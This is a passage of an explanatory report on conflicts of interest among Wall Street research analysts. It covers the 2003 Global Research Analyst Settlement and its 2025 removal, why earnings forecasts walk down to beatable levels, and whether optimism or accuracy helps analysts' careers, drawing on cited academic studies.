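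Federal, state and industry regulators then formed a joint task force to investigate other banks. According to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, investigators alleged that bankers influenced analysts' pay by helping to evaluate them, and also influenced which companies analysts would start or continue to cover. They also alleged that analysts joined sales presentations at which bankers implicitly promised favourable research. CNN Money's *Wall St. deal is finalized* (2003) reported an example from the court papers, in which a UBS Warburg analyst recommended a banking client, Interspeed, while criticising it in private.

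Emails can show whether analysts believed their own recommendations, which returns data cannot. If an analyst privately thinks little of a share but publicly recommends it, the recommendation can't be explained as a sincere mistake or as the result of firms hiring the most enthusiastic analysts. But investigators look for the worst messages, so the emails cannot show how common the practice was.

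They also don't show how much investors lost. According to GAO, the economist Erik Sirri argued that the enforcement cases never clearly connected the conflicts with investors' losses. But GAO also cites Gus De Franco, Hai Lu and Florin Vasvari (2007), who studied trading in the periods when analysts at the settling banks had allegedly issued biased recommendations. They found signs that money had passed systematically from individual investors to institutions.

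### What the banks agreed to

On April 28, 2003, ten large banks agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement, and two more joined on similar terms in 2004. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) divides the first ten banks' payments into $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in surrendered profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. The total is about $1.39 billion, usually rounded to $1.4 billion. Citigroup paid the most, $400 million, and Merrill Lynch and Credit Suisse First Boston paid $200 million each. Regulators also barred Blodget and Jack Grubman, an analyst at Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney, from the industry for life. Blodget had to pay $4 million and Grubman $15 million.

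The settlement required these banks to keep research and investment banking physically apart. Bankers could no longer influence what analysts were paid or decide which companies they covered, and analysts could no longer help win banking business. The two departments could communicate only in specified circumstances. The banks also had to give customers research from independent firms, an obligation that ended for most of them in July 2009.

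The duty to publish rating distributions came from new research rules, NASD Rule 2711 and NYSE Rule 472, which the two self-regulatory bodies for US brokers adopted in 2002, before the settlement. The rules covered the whole industry. Every report had to give the percentage of the firm's ratings that were "buy", "hold" and "sell". Firms also had to use labels in their plain sense, so a "hold" rating "should not mean or imply that an investor should sell a security". The rules also restricted contact between bankers and analysts, though in some respects less strictly than the settlement did.

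### Fewer "buys", on a shorter scale

The share of "buys" fell by 32 percentage points between mid-2000 and June 2003. The fall began two years before the rules, as share prices dropped and the economy weakened, so the rules can't explain all of it. But nearly half of it came in the second half of 2002, when firms first had to publish the distribution of their recommendations. In those six months, "buys" fell from 60% to 45% and "sells" rose from 5% to 14%. Lehavy thought the economy and the market were partly responsible but that the new rule also played an important role. The timing supports this, although the investigations were in the news during the same months.

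Some of the change was relabelling. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, followed recommendations from 1995 to 2003 and found that eight of the ten settling firms introduced new rating systems when the rules took effect. Their ratings became much more negative at the switch, but share prices did not respond in the usual way, presumably because investors saw that many old "holds" had been renamed "sells". Afterwards, a "hold" from the ten firms came closer to its plain meaning, and investors no longer treated it as bad news, though they still did when it came from other brokers.

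Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, studied recommendations from November 2000 to the end of 2004, during which many brokers moved from five grades to three. Favourable recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and unfavourable ones became more common and less informative. The worked example would predict these changes, but it would also predict that recommendations became more informative overall, and the study found that they became less informative.

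A likely reason is the loss of two grades, since merging "strong buy" with "buy" removes the distinction that large traders had relied on most. Analysts have since partly restored it by labeling their best ideas "top picks". They now use the label extensively, according to *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Companies named as top picks are more likely than other recommended companies to be banking clients, yet top picks have greater investment value than ordinary "buys". Institutions, unlike individual investors, can tell good top picks from bad ones, so the old difference between the two groups has reappeared with the new label.

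GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Six examined whether recommendations had become less favourable, and five of those found that they had. The sixth, by Leslie Boni, found the opposite but did not control for differences between analysts. Results were mixed on whether recommendations had become more profitable or earnings forecasts more accurate.

Two of the ten studies compared analysts' recommendations with their own earnings forecasts. Analysts who believe their forecasts should prefer shares that look cheap relative to the earnings they predict. In one study, analysts tended to prefer shares that looked expensive by this measure before the reforms, and cheap ones afterwards. In the other, the preference for cheap shares became significantly stronger after the reforms. These results are better evidence that analysts became more sincere than a fall in the number of "buys", which analysts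 could produce by lowering every company's rating equally.

### Did banks stop favouring their clients?

The market-wide fall in "buys" could have happened even if analysts still treated clients better than other companies. In Madureira's data, though, an underwriting relationship raised the odds of a favourable new recommendation by 50% before the rules, and this effect largely disappeared afterwards. Kadan and colleagues also found that affiliation no longer affected the chance of a favourable recommendation, but that affiliated analysts were still reluctant to give a negative one.

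Both studies stop within about two and a half years of the new rules. In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller studied a longer period, from 1998 to 2009. They compared the twelve banks covered by the settlement with other banks, which were subject only to the industry rules. They measured each recommendation against the median for the same share, and counted a bank as affiliated if it had underwritten the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. Before the settlement, affiliated analysts at both groups of banks were biased. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks and had gone by the end of the period, but it remained strong at the others.

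The comparison rules out a falling market or a general dislike of analysts after the internet crash as simple explanations, because either should have affected both groups. It also qualifies the findings of Barber and colleagues about Rule 2711. Publishing a rating distribution may push a firm to give fewer "buys" overall, but the firm can still reserve more of them for its clients.

It is harder to say which part of the settlement worked. The sanctioned banks faced stricter separation between research and investment banking, large penalties, public embarrassment and a documented record that would count against them in any later case. Larocque attributes the change to banks expecting worse consequences from biased research, which could come from any of these. In the first years after the settlement, only analysts who had been at the sanctioned banks before it still showed bias. At the other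 banks, newly hired analysts were biased too. This suggests that the sanctioned banks changed whom they hired or how they trained them.

"Sell" recommendations are still rare despite these changes. The sanctioned banks had stopped favouring their clients by 2009, yet fewer than one in twenty ratings of S&P 500 companies was a "sell" in 2026. The settlement probably removed the extra favour shown to banking clients but left analysts' general reluctance to criticise companies in place. Bias at other banks may also contribute, and analysts may use "sell" more often for companies too small to be in the index.

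### Letting analysts back into share sales

In the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012, Congress relaxed some of the limits. It let analysts take a larger part in the IPOs of "emerging growth companies", a category for smaller issuers, but did not relax the restrictions on how banks pay analysts. This makes the Act a useful test of how contact with the deal affects analysts when the pay rules stay the same.

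In *The consequences to analyst involvement in the IPO process*, Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) studied more than 1,000 IPOs from 2004 to 2014, using companies outside the category as a control group. Analysts whom the Act allowed to be more involved wrote first reports that were more optimistic and less accurate. Share prices reacted less to these reports, so investors seem to have discounted some of the optimism, but not enough. Those who bought after the first reports lost more than 3% by the company's next earnings announcement. The analysts' optimism also became more closely associated with the company's visibility and the bank's fees.

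Limits on pay were therefore not enough to keep research neutral in this case. Working alongside bankers and managers may have made the analysts more sympathetic, or more aware of what the bank needed. Selection could also contribute, since a company that meets the analysts earlier can more easily choose the bank whose analyst likes it most.

Free Writings (2018), a blog on securities law, questioned how one could measure the change in analysts' involvement after the Act. The objection is fair, because the Act permitted more involvement without requiring it. If most banks were slow to change their practices, the average effect would understate the effect of involvement where it occurred. But something else about small new companies after 2012 might then explain part of the result, and a control group of larger companies would not fully remove that influence.

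### The end of the settlement's restrictions

In 2010 a court removed some of the settlement's terms, mostly those that overlapped with industry rules. GAO noted in 2012 that investors' protection varied depending on which bank had written the research, and it advised the SEC to formally assess whether the remaining terms should apply to everyone. In 2015 the industry adopted a broader rule, FINRA Rule 2241, which the banks later argued had made the settlement unnecessary. They filed motions in June and December 2025 to end the remaining terms. These included a firewall on communication between analysts and bankers, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025).

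The SEC (2025) consented on December 5, 2025. It cited Rule 2241 and a clause in the original judgments that allowed new rules to replace the settlement, and said it believed the change was in the public interest. The court has since approved the change, according to Cook's *Time to Move On*.

Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that Wall Street's analysts might become corrupt again. He particularly worried about losing the requirement for a chaperone whenever analysts and bankers communicated. Robert Cook, who runs the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), replied that Rule 2241 still bars bankers from influencing analysts' pay and analysts from soliciting banking business, and that it covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement. Cook also pointed out that, despite the chaperones, analysts at several settlement banks had broken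 the rules on soliciting business in a proposed 2014 IPO, as had an analyst at a bank outside the settlement.

Cook was defending his own organisation's rule, and one case is weak evidence of how often the settlement prevented misconduct. The findings of Corwin and colleagues are less reassuring, because the bias persisted at banks subject only to the industry rules. But their data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241, which is stricter in several respects than the rule it replaced. All the banks now work under the same rules, which allows a new comparison. If analysts at the formerly sanctioned banks begin to favour clients again, that will be evidence that the settlement's extra restrictions had helped to reduce the bias.

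## Why do earnings forecasts start too high and end low enough to beat?

Analysts' earnings forecasts for US companies have tended to start above the eventual result and fall as the announcement approaches, often until the company can beat them. Researchers call this pattern the walk-down. It suits company managers, who welcome a "buy" rating at any time but have a problem when they report earnings below the forecast. One explanation is that analysts are doing managers a favour. But honest forecasters could produce much of the same pattern, which also appears in economists' forecasts of national output.

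### Twenty cents too high, then a cent too low

Suppose a company called Alder Pumps has a share price of $40 and will earn $2.00 a share this year. In January the consensus forecast is $2.20. Sales disappoint in the spring, and analysts trim their forecasts. In October the company issues earnings guidance (a public estimate of its coming results) of $1.95 to $2.01. Analysts cut their forecasts again, to just below the top of that range.

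| Date | Consensus forecast | Forecast error (% of share price) |
|---|---|---|
| January | $2.20 | +0.50 |
| May | $2.12 | +0.30 |
| October, before guidance | $2.06 | +0.15 |
| January, just before the results | $1.99 | −0.025 |

The company then reports $2.00 and beats expectations by a cent, although it has earned 9% less than analysts expected a year earlier.

Whether forecasts look optimistic or pessimistic therefore depends on when a researcher measures them. The first three forecasts are optimistic and the last is pessimistic. The average of all four is optimistic by 0.23% of the share price, but a researcher who used only the last forecast would conclude that analysts are too cautious. Studies of the 1980s generally found optimism, and many later studies of the final weeks found pessimism.

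Guidance more often pushes forecasts down than up. FactSet classifies guidance as negative if the midpoint of the company's range is below the previous day's average forecast, as Alder's was. Butters reports that over the past five years, an average of 62 S&P 500 companies have issued negative guidance for each quarter and 44 have issued positive guidance.

### A target to beat before selling shares

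Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, argued that managers guide analysts towards a forecast the company can beat when the managers or the company are about to sell shares. Companies usually sell new shares in the weeks after announcing results. Directors and officers also tend to sell then, because many companies ban them from trading in the period before the announcement. About 80% of companies had such a ban by 1997. Both the companies and their insiders therefore benefit from a high share price just after the announcement.

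That price depends partly on the latest forecast. Earlier research found that shares fall more after a small miss than rise after an equally small beat, and that investors paid a premium for companies that beat the latest forecast, even if the companies had talked that forecast down. Alder's managers would rather beat a forecast of $1.99 by one cent than miss a forecast of $2.06 by six cents.

Analysts have reasons to cooperate with managers. They need access to them, and their employers may reward them for staying on good terms with the companies they cover.

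High forecasts early in the year could also help managers by improving investors' opinion of the company, but the argument does not depend on this. Richardson and colleagues allowed that the early optimism might come from pressure, from analysts choosing to cover companies they like, or from sincere error. Their argument requires only that a separate force pushes the final forecasts below reported earnings.

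In a study of earnings forecasts from 1984 to 2001, the median forecast started too high in every period and then fell. In the 1980s it was still too high when the results came out, but from 1992 it ended slightly too low. By the late 1990s it fell below the actual result about three months before annual results were announced. The median final forecast at that time was only about one cent too low.

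The timing fits their explanation reasonably well. Between 1980 and 1994, the average value of chief executives' stock options grew by more than 680%, while salaries and bonuses grew by 97%. In 1991 US regulators also made it easier for executives to sell shares immediately after exercising an option. But the 1990s were also a long boom, in which unexpectedly good profits could have made the last forecasts look too low. Insiders also became net sellers less often, after 61% of announcements in 1998–2001 compared with 67% in 1984–88, although the average value of what they sold almost quadrupled.

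A more direct test compares companies by whether their insiders were net sellers in the 20 trading days after quarterly results. Across 53,653 results, the final forecast was pessimistic, meaning that earnings met or beat it, 66% of the time when insiders were net sellers and 54% of the time when they were not. Among quarters that began with an optimistic forecast, 27% ended with a pessimistic one when insiders then sold, compared with 21% when they did not.

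Managers may simply sell after good news, without having planned anything. If Alder has an unexpectedly strong quarter, it will beat the forecast, its share price will rise, and its managers may decide to take some profit. Richardson and colleagues therefore looked at forecasts that switched from optimism to pessimism, since a pleasant surprise alone would not require the forecast to start too high. This makes the innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a company can have bad news in the first month of a quarter and good news in the third. Companies whose insiders sold were also larger, faster-growing and more profitable than the others. After controlling for these differences, a switch was still about a fifth more likely when insiders sold.

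The full switch is also less common than the word "walk-down" implies. Even when insiders sold, 73% of the quarters that began with an optimistic forecast also ended with one. The test covered about 25,400 such quarters, so switches account for at most about a fifth of the cases in which companies met or beat the final forecast. In the rest, the forecast was already low enough when the quarter began, perhaps because analysts had cut it earlier in the year.

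The results for companies' own share sales are in the same direction but weaker. A company that issued new shares worth 10% of its market value in the next quarter was about 3% more likely to meet or beat the forecast.

### Good news that stays out of the forecast

These data include no direct observations of managers asking for lower forecasts. The other material analysts publish with their forecasts is better evidence of whether they believe those forecasts. Philip Berger, Chad Ham and Zachary Kaplan studied 8,860 analysts covering 7,933 companies, according to a summary by Washington University in St. Louis. The American Accounting Association reports that their sample had 847,471 observations, each for one analyst, one company and one quarter, and that they added reports by 142 randomly selected analysts.

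Analysts cut their forecasts of current-quarter earnings more often than they raised them (19.5% of the time against 13%), but raised their price targets and forecasts of later earnings more often than they cut them (11.2% against 9.3%). These other revisions also predicted the errors in the analyst's own current-quarter forecast. Companies whose price targets had gone up were the most likely to meet or beat the earnings forecast, so analysts seem to have left favourable information they had out of that forecast.

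In the invented case, an analyst might come to expect $2.05 from Alder but leave the published forecast at $1.99, which the company can still beat. The analyst raises the price target from $44 to $47 and writes that Alder looks likely to beat expectations. Clients who receive the report learn the good news, but people who see only the consensus on a website do not.

The link between analysts' other signals and the errors in their forecasts was much stronger for good news than for bad. Analysts might also leave a forecast alone because a few cents are not worth reworking a spreadsheet, but that should keep out good and bad news equally. In the written reports, predictions of a beat outnumbered predictions of a miss by about 30%. This comparison of analysts' forecasts with their own other opinions is some of the best evidence that they cater to managers, because a recession or a difference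 in optimism between analysts would not easily explain the results.

Analysts don't have to cut a forecast to make it beatable if they can get the same result by not raising it. Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn (2022), in *Understanding Analyst Behavior*, followed individual analysts from 2002 to 2017 and found a walk-down in only 23.6% of 182,712 cases, each covering one analyst's forecasts for one company and year. The consensus can fall even if most analysts do not walk their forecasts down, for example because a minority make large cuts or because pessimists publish late.

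### Economists with no managers to please

The strongest rival explanation comes from forecasts of the whole economy. Each quarter, about 35 economists predict US gross domestic product (GDP) for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They work for banks, universities, trade associations and labour unions, and the survey publishes their forecasts anonymously, so they have little to gain by pleasing anyone. The government also does not guide them towards a growth figure that it can beat.

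In *On the Origins of Forecast Walk-Downs*, Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng (2021) found that the survey's forecasts from 1985 to 2015 also walked down. Economists started out too optimistic about growth in a given quarter and lowered their forecasts over the following year. Federal Reserve Board staff did the same in the projections they prepare for interest-rate meetings, where accuracy matters a lot.

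The result also appears among economists who forecast at every stage, so late entry by pessimists does not explain it. Removing profits from GDP made no difference, so the result is not a by-product of analysts' optimism about company profits. Forecasts of employment, industrial production and housebuilding showed the same pattern.

Patatoukas and colleagues attribute this pattern to the shape of the business cycle. Recoveries tend to be gradual, while downturns are steep and come with little warning. Suppose growth is 5% in nine quarters out of ten and −3% in the tenth, and nobody can tell a year ahead which quarter will be the bad one. A forecaster who always predicts the most likely outcome, 5%, will be right nine times and 8 points too high once. As the bad quarter approaches, the forecaster sees signs of it and cuts that quarter's forecast to −3%. The average forecast across the ten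 quarters therefore starts at 5% and falls to 4.2%, even if the forecaster has no motive to mislead.

Downturns that are hard to foresee produce average optimism only if forecasters predict the most likely outcome, or if the period studied contains more or deeper recessions than anyone could reasonably have expected. A forecaster who allowed for the bad quarter from the start would predict 4.2% every time and have no average bias in the long run. Patatoukas and colleagues stress that in a short record a few very large cuts dominate the average.

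The economists' forecasts were an average of 2.31 percentage points too high in quarters with below-median growth and 1.16 points too low in the other quarters. Sorting quarters by actual growth makes any forecaster's predictions look too high in the weaker half and too low in the stronger half, but it does not explain why the errors were twice as large in the weaker half.

The same forces affect company earnings. Patatoukas and colleagues added up analysts' earnings forecasts for individual companies from 1994 to 2015 and compared the revisions with those in the GDP forecasts. The GDP revisions explained nearly half of the variation over time in the earnings revisions. They explained 47% of the variation in cyclical industries, such as consumer discretionary goods and finance, and 14% in defensive ones, such as health care and utilities.

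### What the business cycle leaves unexplained

Explaining half of the variation is different from explaining half of the walk-down. If analysts cut every forecast by 5% to please managers, in good years and bad, those cuts would add nothing to the variation over time, and GDP could appear to explain all of it. The other half of the variation would include the effects of things like a change in drug prices or a new technology, so it isn't necessarily due to incentives.

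The average size of the cuts is more informative. The table uses figures from Patatoukas and colleagues, in per cent. The last column is the difference between the previous two, and shows how much more analysts cut their forecasts than the results justified.

| Industries | GDP growth | Average cut in forecast | Shortfall of result from first forecast | Excess cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical | Below median | 19.10 | 18.87 | 0.23 |
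| Cyclical | Above median | 7.26 | 4.79 | 2.47 |
| Defensive | Below median | 7.26 | 4.33 | 2.93 |
| Defensive | Above median | 5.51 | 3.65 | 1.86 |

Downturns matter, since analysts made by far their largest cuts for cyclical companies in weak quarters. But analysts also started too high in the stronger quarters, when economists had tended to underestimate growth. They did so even for defensive companies, whose profits depend least on the economy. Surprise recessions can hardly explain that. Other possible explanations are that individual companies have sudden setbacks, such as a failed product, and that analysts prefer to cover companies they like.

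The excess cuts are harder to explain. A forecaster surprised by a recession should cut until the forecast is about right and then stop. Analysts cut too far in all four groups, and overshot least where the economy did the most damage. Some of the overshoot may still be honest error, because the same arithmetic implies that the GDP forecasts ended about 0.2 percentage points too low, measured against official figures that include later revisions.

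In one check, Richardson and colleagues compared companies separately in each of 60 quarters, so that every company in a comparison faced the same economy. Final forecasts were still significantly lower, relative to results, at companies whose insiders went on to sell shares. The link with companies' own share issues became only marginally significant.

The business cycle therefore probably explains a large part of the early optimism and most of the biggest cuts. Incentives better explain why forecasts so often end just below the result and why analysts leave good news out of them. Patatoukas and colleagues argue that a walk-down can occur without these incentives, but they do not reject incentives as an explanation for those two patterns.

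### Raised estimates in 2026

Analysts have recently raised many of the forecasts they would normally have cut. FactSet adds up the median forecasts for all S&P 500 companies to get one earnings figure for the index. Over the past 20 years, analysts have lowered this figure by an average of 4.2% during the quarter it covers, and over the past five years by 2.0%. In the second quarter of 2026 they raised it by 3.4%, the largest increase since 2021, according to Butters. They raised the third-quarter figure by 1.2% in July and August (Butters, 2026, *Analysts Increasing EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies For 2nd Straight Quarter*).

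FactSet had also recorded increases in the last two quarters of 2025. But in January and February 2026, analysts cut their first-quarter forecasts by 1.5%, according to *Analysts Lowering Quarterly EPS Estimates for First Time Since Q2 2025* (Butters, 2026).

The increases came from a few industries. In the second quarter, analysts raised forecasts for energy companies by 61.5% and for technology companies by 8.7%, but cut forecasts in five of the eleven sectors. In July and August, they cut forecasts in seven. Forecasts kept drifting down as usual in much of the market, while unexpectedly high profits elsewhere raised the total.

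Company guidance also turned positive. For the third quarter, a record 72 of the 116 companies that gave guidance (62%) set it above analysts' forecasts, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America has never been this upbeat about future profits* (2026). The ten-year average is 41%.

Companies nevertheless kept beating the forecasts. Of the 88% of the index's companies that had reported third-quarter results, 84% had earned more than analysts expected, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). But total earnings were only 2.7% above the forecasts, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%. If the boom had kept surprising analysts, the margins would probably have been large. Frequent but narrow beats suggest instead that analysts set their forecasts slightly below what they expected, although a few large companies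 with poor results could also have pulled the total down. Either way, forecasts can end low enough to beat without starting too high.

Forecasts for the whole of 2026 started too low. At the end of 2025, analysts expected the S&P 500 to earn $311.30 per share. By December 3, 2026, their forecast had risen to $367.07, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of either explanation, because incentives should have made the early forecast too high and upturns are supposed to be easier to foresee than downturns.

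Over the past 25 years, forecasts made at the start of the year were 5.9% too high on average, but they were too high in only 16 of those years. A fair coin tossed 25 times would land heads at least 16 times about 11% of the time. The large average and the many exceptions suggest that a few years in which forecasts were far too high account for much of the average, as the business-cycle explanation would predict. This unevenness also makes the bias hard to correct for in any single year. An investor who adjusted the 2026 forecast for the average bias would have lowered it from $311 to about $294 and made it less accurate.

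## Does optimism help an analyst's career more than accuracy?

Both seem to help. In US data from the 1980s and 1990s, analysts with very inaccurate forecasts were more likely to lose their jobs or move to less prestigious firms, while unusually optimistic analysts were more likely to move to more prestigious ones. The evidence does not show that optimism mattered more overall. Annual pay depended mainly on other things, such as investors' votes and underwriting fees.

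### What earns an analyst a bonus

Banks rarely disclose what they pay analysts, but *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011) uses one leading Wall Street bank's pay records for 1988 to 2005. In 2005 dollars, the median analyst earned about $398,000 in 1994, $1.15 million in 2001 and $648,000 in 2005. Bonuses accounted for almost all of these swings.

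Four factors explained most of the differences in pay between analysts. Those whom investors voted stars in the *Institutional Investor* poll earned 61% more than similar colleagues, and those on the *Wall Street Journal*'s annual list of top stock-pickers earned 23% more. Pay was also about 7% higher for each $1 million in share-underwriting fees that the bank received from companies the analyst covered, or roughly $45,000 at the 2005 median pay. Analysts who covered larger companies also earned more.

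The researchers found no effect of forecast accuracy on pay, however they measured accuracy. The bank's research director said of accuracy, "I have never tracked it", and considered analysts good if clients paid for their services.

The magazine's star label seems to have affected pay less than the votes behind it. Among analysts with the same number of votes, stars earned no more than others. Institutional investors use similar votes to decide which brokers handle their trades, so the bank was probably rewarding analysts for the commissions they attracted. The bank also counted each analyst's individual meetings with investors, which averaged 140 in 2005, and corporate marketing events, which averaged eight. Marketing events usually depend on the goodwill of company managers.

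An ordinary improvement in accuracy did not raise an analyst's pay that year, but very poor forecasts could end an analyst's time at the bank. Analysts who left for a lower-status firm or stopped publishing forecasts had made larger errors than their colleagues. Groysberg and colleagues found similar pay patterns at a second large bank, but they did not test whether optimistic forecasts raised pay.

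### Who moved up

The main evidence on optimism comes from Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), which followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 US brokers from 1983 to 2000. Hong and Kubik had no pay data, so they studied moves between firms. Each year, they classed the ten brokers with the most stars in the *Institutional Investor* poll as high-status and the rest as low-status. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, about 2.7% of those at low-status firms moved up in a given year, and about 7.8% of those at high-status firms moved down.

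To measure accuracy, they ranked the analysts covering each company by the size of their errors:

accuracy score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of analysts − 1)

If five analysts covered a company, the most accurate scored 100, the second 75 and the last 0. Each analyst's overall accuracy score was an average across companies and three years. The optimism score was the share of an analyst's forecasts that were above the average of the other analysts' forecasts, so an analyst could count as optimistic even if the company earned more than he or she had forecast.

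The table shows how the chance of moving differed from that of other analysts. The figures for optimism compare analysts with similar accuracy.

| Analysts | Moving up | Moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tenth | 41% more likely | 32% less likely (not significant) |
| Least accurate tenth | 52% less likely | 62% more likely |
| Most optimistic tenth | 90% more likely | 38% less likely |
| Least optimistic tenth | No significant difference | No significant difference |

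The paper's introduction puts the gain for the most accurate analysts at 52%, but the detailed results put it at 41% and give 52% as the loss for the least accurate.

Hong and Kubik illustrate the reward for optimism with press accounts of Merrill Lynch's internet analysts. Jonathan Cohen relied on valuation models and would not accept companies' own projections. After he left, Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who was more willing to accept them.

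### Why the 90% and the 41% are not a contest

The 90% figure controls for accuracy, but the 41% figure does not control for optimism. The consensus was usually above actual earnings, so analysts who forecast even higher earnings tended to be less accurate. An analyst who simply raised every forecast would probably have lost some accuracy, and with it part of the career benefit of optimism.

The result also depends on which analysts one compares. If the estimates are applied to the average rate, the most accurate tenth had about a 3.9% chance of moving up each year and the least accurate tenth about 1.3%, a threefold difference. The most optimistic tenth had just over a 5% chance and the least optimistic about 2.5%, a twofold difference. Accuracy mattered more by this rough comparison. Optimism looks stronger in the headline figures because its effect was concentrated among the most optimistic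 analysts, while much of the effect of accuracy was a penalty for the least accurate.

The 90% figure is also based on few promotions. The study had 6,143 yearly observations of analysts who could move up, so the most optimistic tenth would be about 614. At the average rate, about 17 promotions would be expected in that group, and a 90% increase would make that about 32, or 15 more. In the underlying statistical model, the gap between the estimates for optimism and accuracy is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

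These figures also don't show that optimism caused the promotions. Hong and Kubik suggest that writing an optimistic report that investors find credible may take skill. If so, brokers may have been hiring analysts for their persuasiveness, and those analysts also happened to publish high forecasts.

Brokers slightly favor accuracy over optimism in their internal decisions. Hong and Kubik looked at which analysts stopped covering prominent companies while staying at the same firm and in the same industry. Inaccurate analysts were over 20% more likely than others to lose coverage of a company that at least 20 analysts followed. Optimistic analysts seemed less likely to lose such coverage, but the effect was slightly smaller than that of accuracy and was estimated imprecisely.

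### Access to managers

Optimism may also help an analyst's career indirectly, if managers give better information to analysts who please them. Ke and Yu (2006) tested this in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management*, using forecasts from 1983 to June 2000, shortly before a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, banned companies from giving material information to selected analysts. They compared each analyst's first and last forecast of a company's annual earnings with the actual result. In 26% of cases, the first forecast was too high and the last was equal to or below the result, which is the walk-down pattern in a single analyst's forecasts.

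These analysts' last forecasts ranked about 6.5 points higher for accuracy, on a 100-point scale, than those of others covering the same company. Analysts who followed the pattern more often were also less likely to lose their jobs, even compared with equally accurate colleagues. Both links were generally stronger where managers were selling many of their own shares, which gives managers more reason to want a beatable forecast. The links were also generally stronger where earnings were hard to predict, which makes private information more valuable.

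This fits an exchange of favours, but the data contain no record of what managers told anyone. The pattern can also be seen only once the result is known. If all analysts start too high, and the best-informed one follows the news most closely and finishes a cent below the result, that analyst will show the same pattern without having tried to please the company. Ke and Yu found that the link remained after allowing for the accuracy of the first forecast, which makes general skill a less likely explanation, but they caution that they found only associations.

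In their data, an average of 15% of analysts lost their jobs each year. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy lowered an analyst's chance of losing their job by about 3.9 percentage points, while the same increase in the use of the high-then-low pattern lowered it by about 1 point. Accuracy therefore seems to have mattered about four times as much as this bias for keeping a job, though the bias may also have helped indirectly by making forecasts more accurate.

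Ke and Yu also found that analysts who forecast above the consensus were *more* likely to lose their jobs, which seems to contradict Hong and Kubik. The two studies define a bad outcome differently. Hong and Kubik counted only moves from a high-status broker to a low-status one, while about nine in ten of the analysts Ke and Yu counted as losing their jobs had disappeared from the forecast database. Some of them may have left for better jobs. Optimism may also be risky, leading some analysts to better firms and others out of the profession.

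### Forecasting a possible employer's profits

Analysts who cover banks have an unusual reason to please the companies they write about, because some of those banks could hire them. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied 228 such analysts from 1999 to 2006, excluding those who already worked at the top brokers. They compared each analyst's forecasts for banks that employed share analysts with that analyst's forecasts for companies that did not.

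Analysts' first forecasts of the year were 9% more optimistic for possible employers, and their last were 22.6% more pessimistic. These are percentages of the typical forecast error at top brokers, so the differences in earnings per share could be very small. If the top brokers' first forecasts were 10 cents too high on average, 9% would be less than a cent. The difference in the last forecasts was significant only at the 10% level.

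Horton and colleagues then looked at 468 analysts who changed firms. Analysts were more likely to move to a higher-status broker if their last forecasts for banks that might hire them had been more pessimistic, and so easier for the banks to beat. Optimism in their first forecasts made no clear difference, and neither did bias in their forecasts for companies that could not hire them.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the analysts were just optimistic or pessimistic by temperament. But the data identified brokers only by code, so the researchers could not check whether analysts moved to the banks they had favoured. It is also unclear how much a bank's senior managers, who benefit from beating a forecast, influenced hiring in its research department.

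The pattern became stronger after the 2003 settlement. Horton and colleagues think this happened because banks cut their research budgets, which made good jobs scarcer. The settlement did not stop analysts from wanting to work for the banks they covered.

### Rewards without underwriting

Hong and Kubik found that the least accurate analysts were less likely to move down if they covered more companies that their employer had recently taken public, and that optimism protected these analysts more. Both results were significant only at the 10% level. Accuracy also mattered less during the share boom of 1996–2000, when being in the least accurate tenth raised the chance of moving down by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points in 1986–95. The reward for optimism seemed to grow during the boom, but that change could be due to chance.

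But underwriting is unlikely to explain most of the reward for optimism. On average, only about 3% of the companies an analyst covered had recently been taken public by the analyst's employer, though this leaves out deals the bank only hoped to win. Optimistic analysts at low-status brokers, few of which did much underwriting, were still more likely to move up. Ke and Yu found that high-then-low forecasts were linked to accuracy and job security just as strongly at brokers that had never earned money from investment banking.

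Cowen, Groysberg and Healy also found, in *Which types of analyst firms are more optimistic?* (2006), that brokers without an investment bank were more optimistic than those with one, and that optimism was particularly low at the largest underwriters. Large banks may hire better analysts and have more reputation to lose, so this doesn't show that underwriting makes analysts cautious.

Trading commissions probably explain some of the optimism that underwriting cannot. The study *Broker Trading Volume* found that brokers handled more trading when their analysts' earnings forecasts were more optimistic or more accurate. Analysts who changed firms brought trading with them, and brokers were less likely to demote analysts who generated more of it. The data cover 18 large US brokers from 2011 to 2015, so this reward still existed after the 2003 settlement, but they don't show whether it lasted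 into the 2020s.

Accuracy brought in slightly more trading than optimism. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism raised a broker's share of trading by 1.0% of its average level, compared with 1.3% for the same move in accuracy. At a commission of three cents a share, these increases were worth about $19,000 and $27,000 a year per analyst. But analysts whose optimistic forecasts had attracted more trading became more optimistic the following year, while those whose accurate forecasts had attracted more trading did not become more accurate. This may be because raising a forecast takes little effort, while making it more accurate takes extra research.

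## How much optimism comes from analysts saying nothing?

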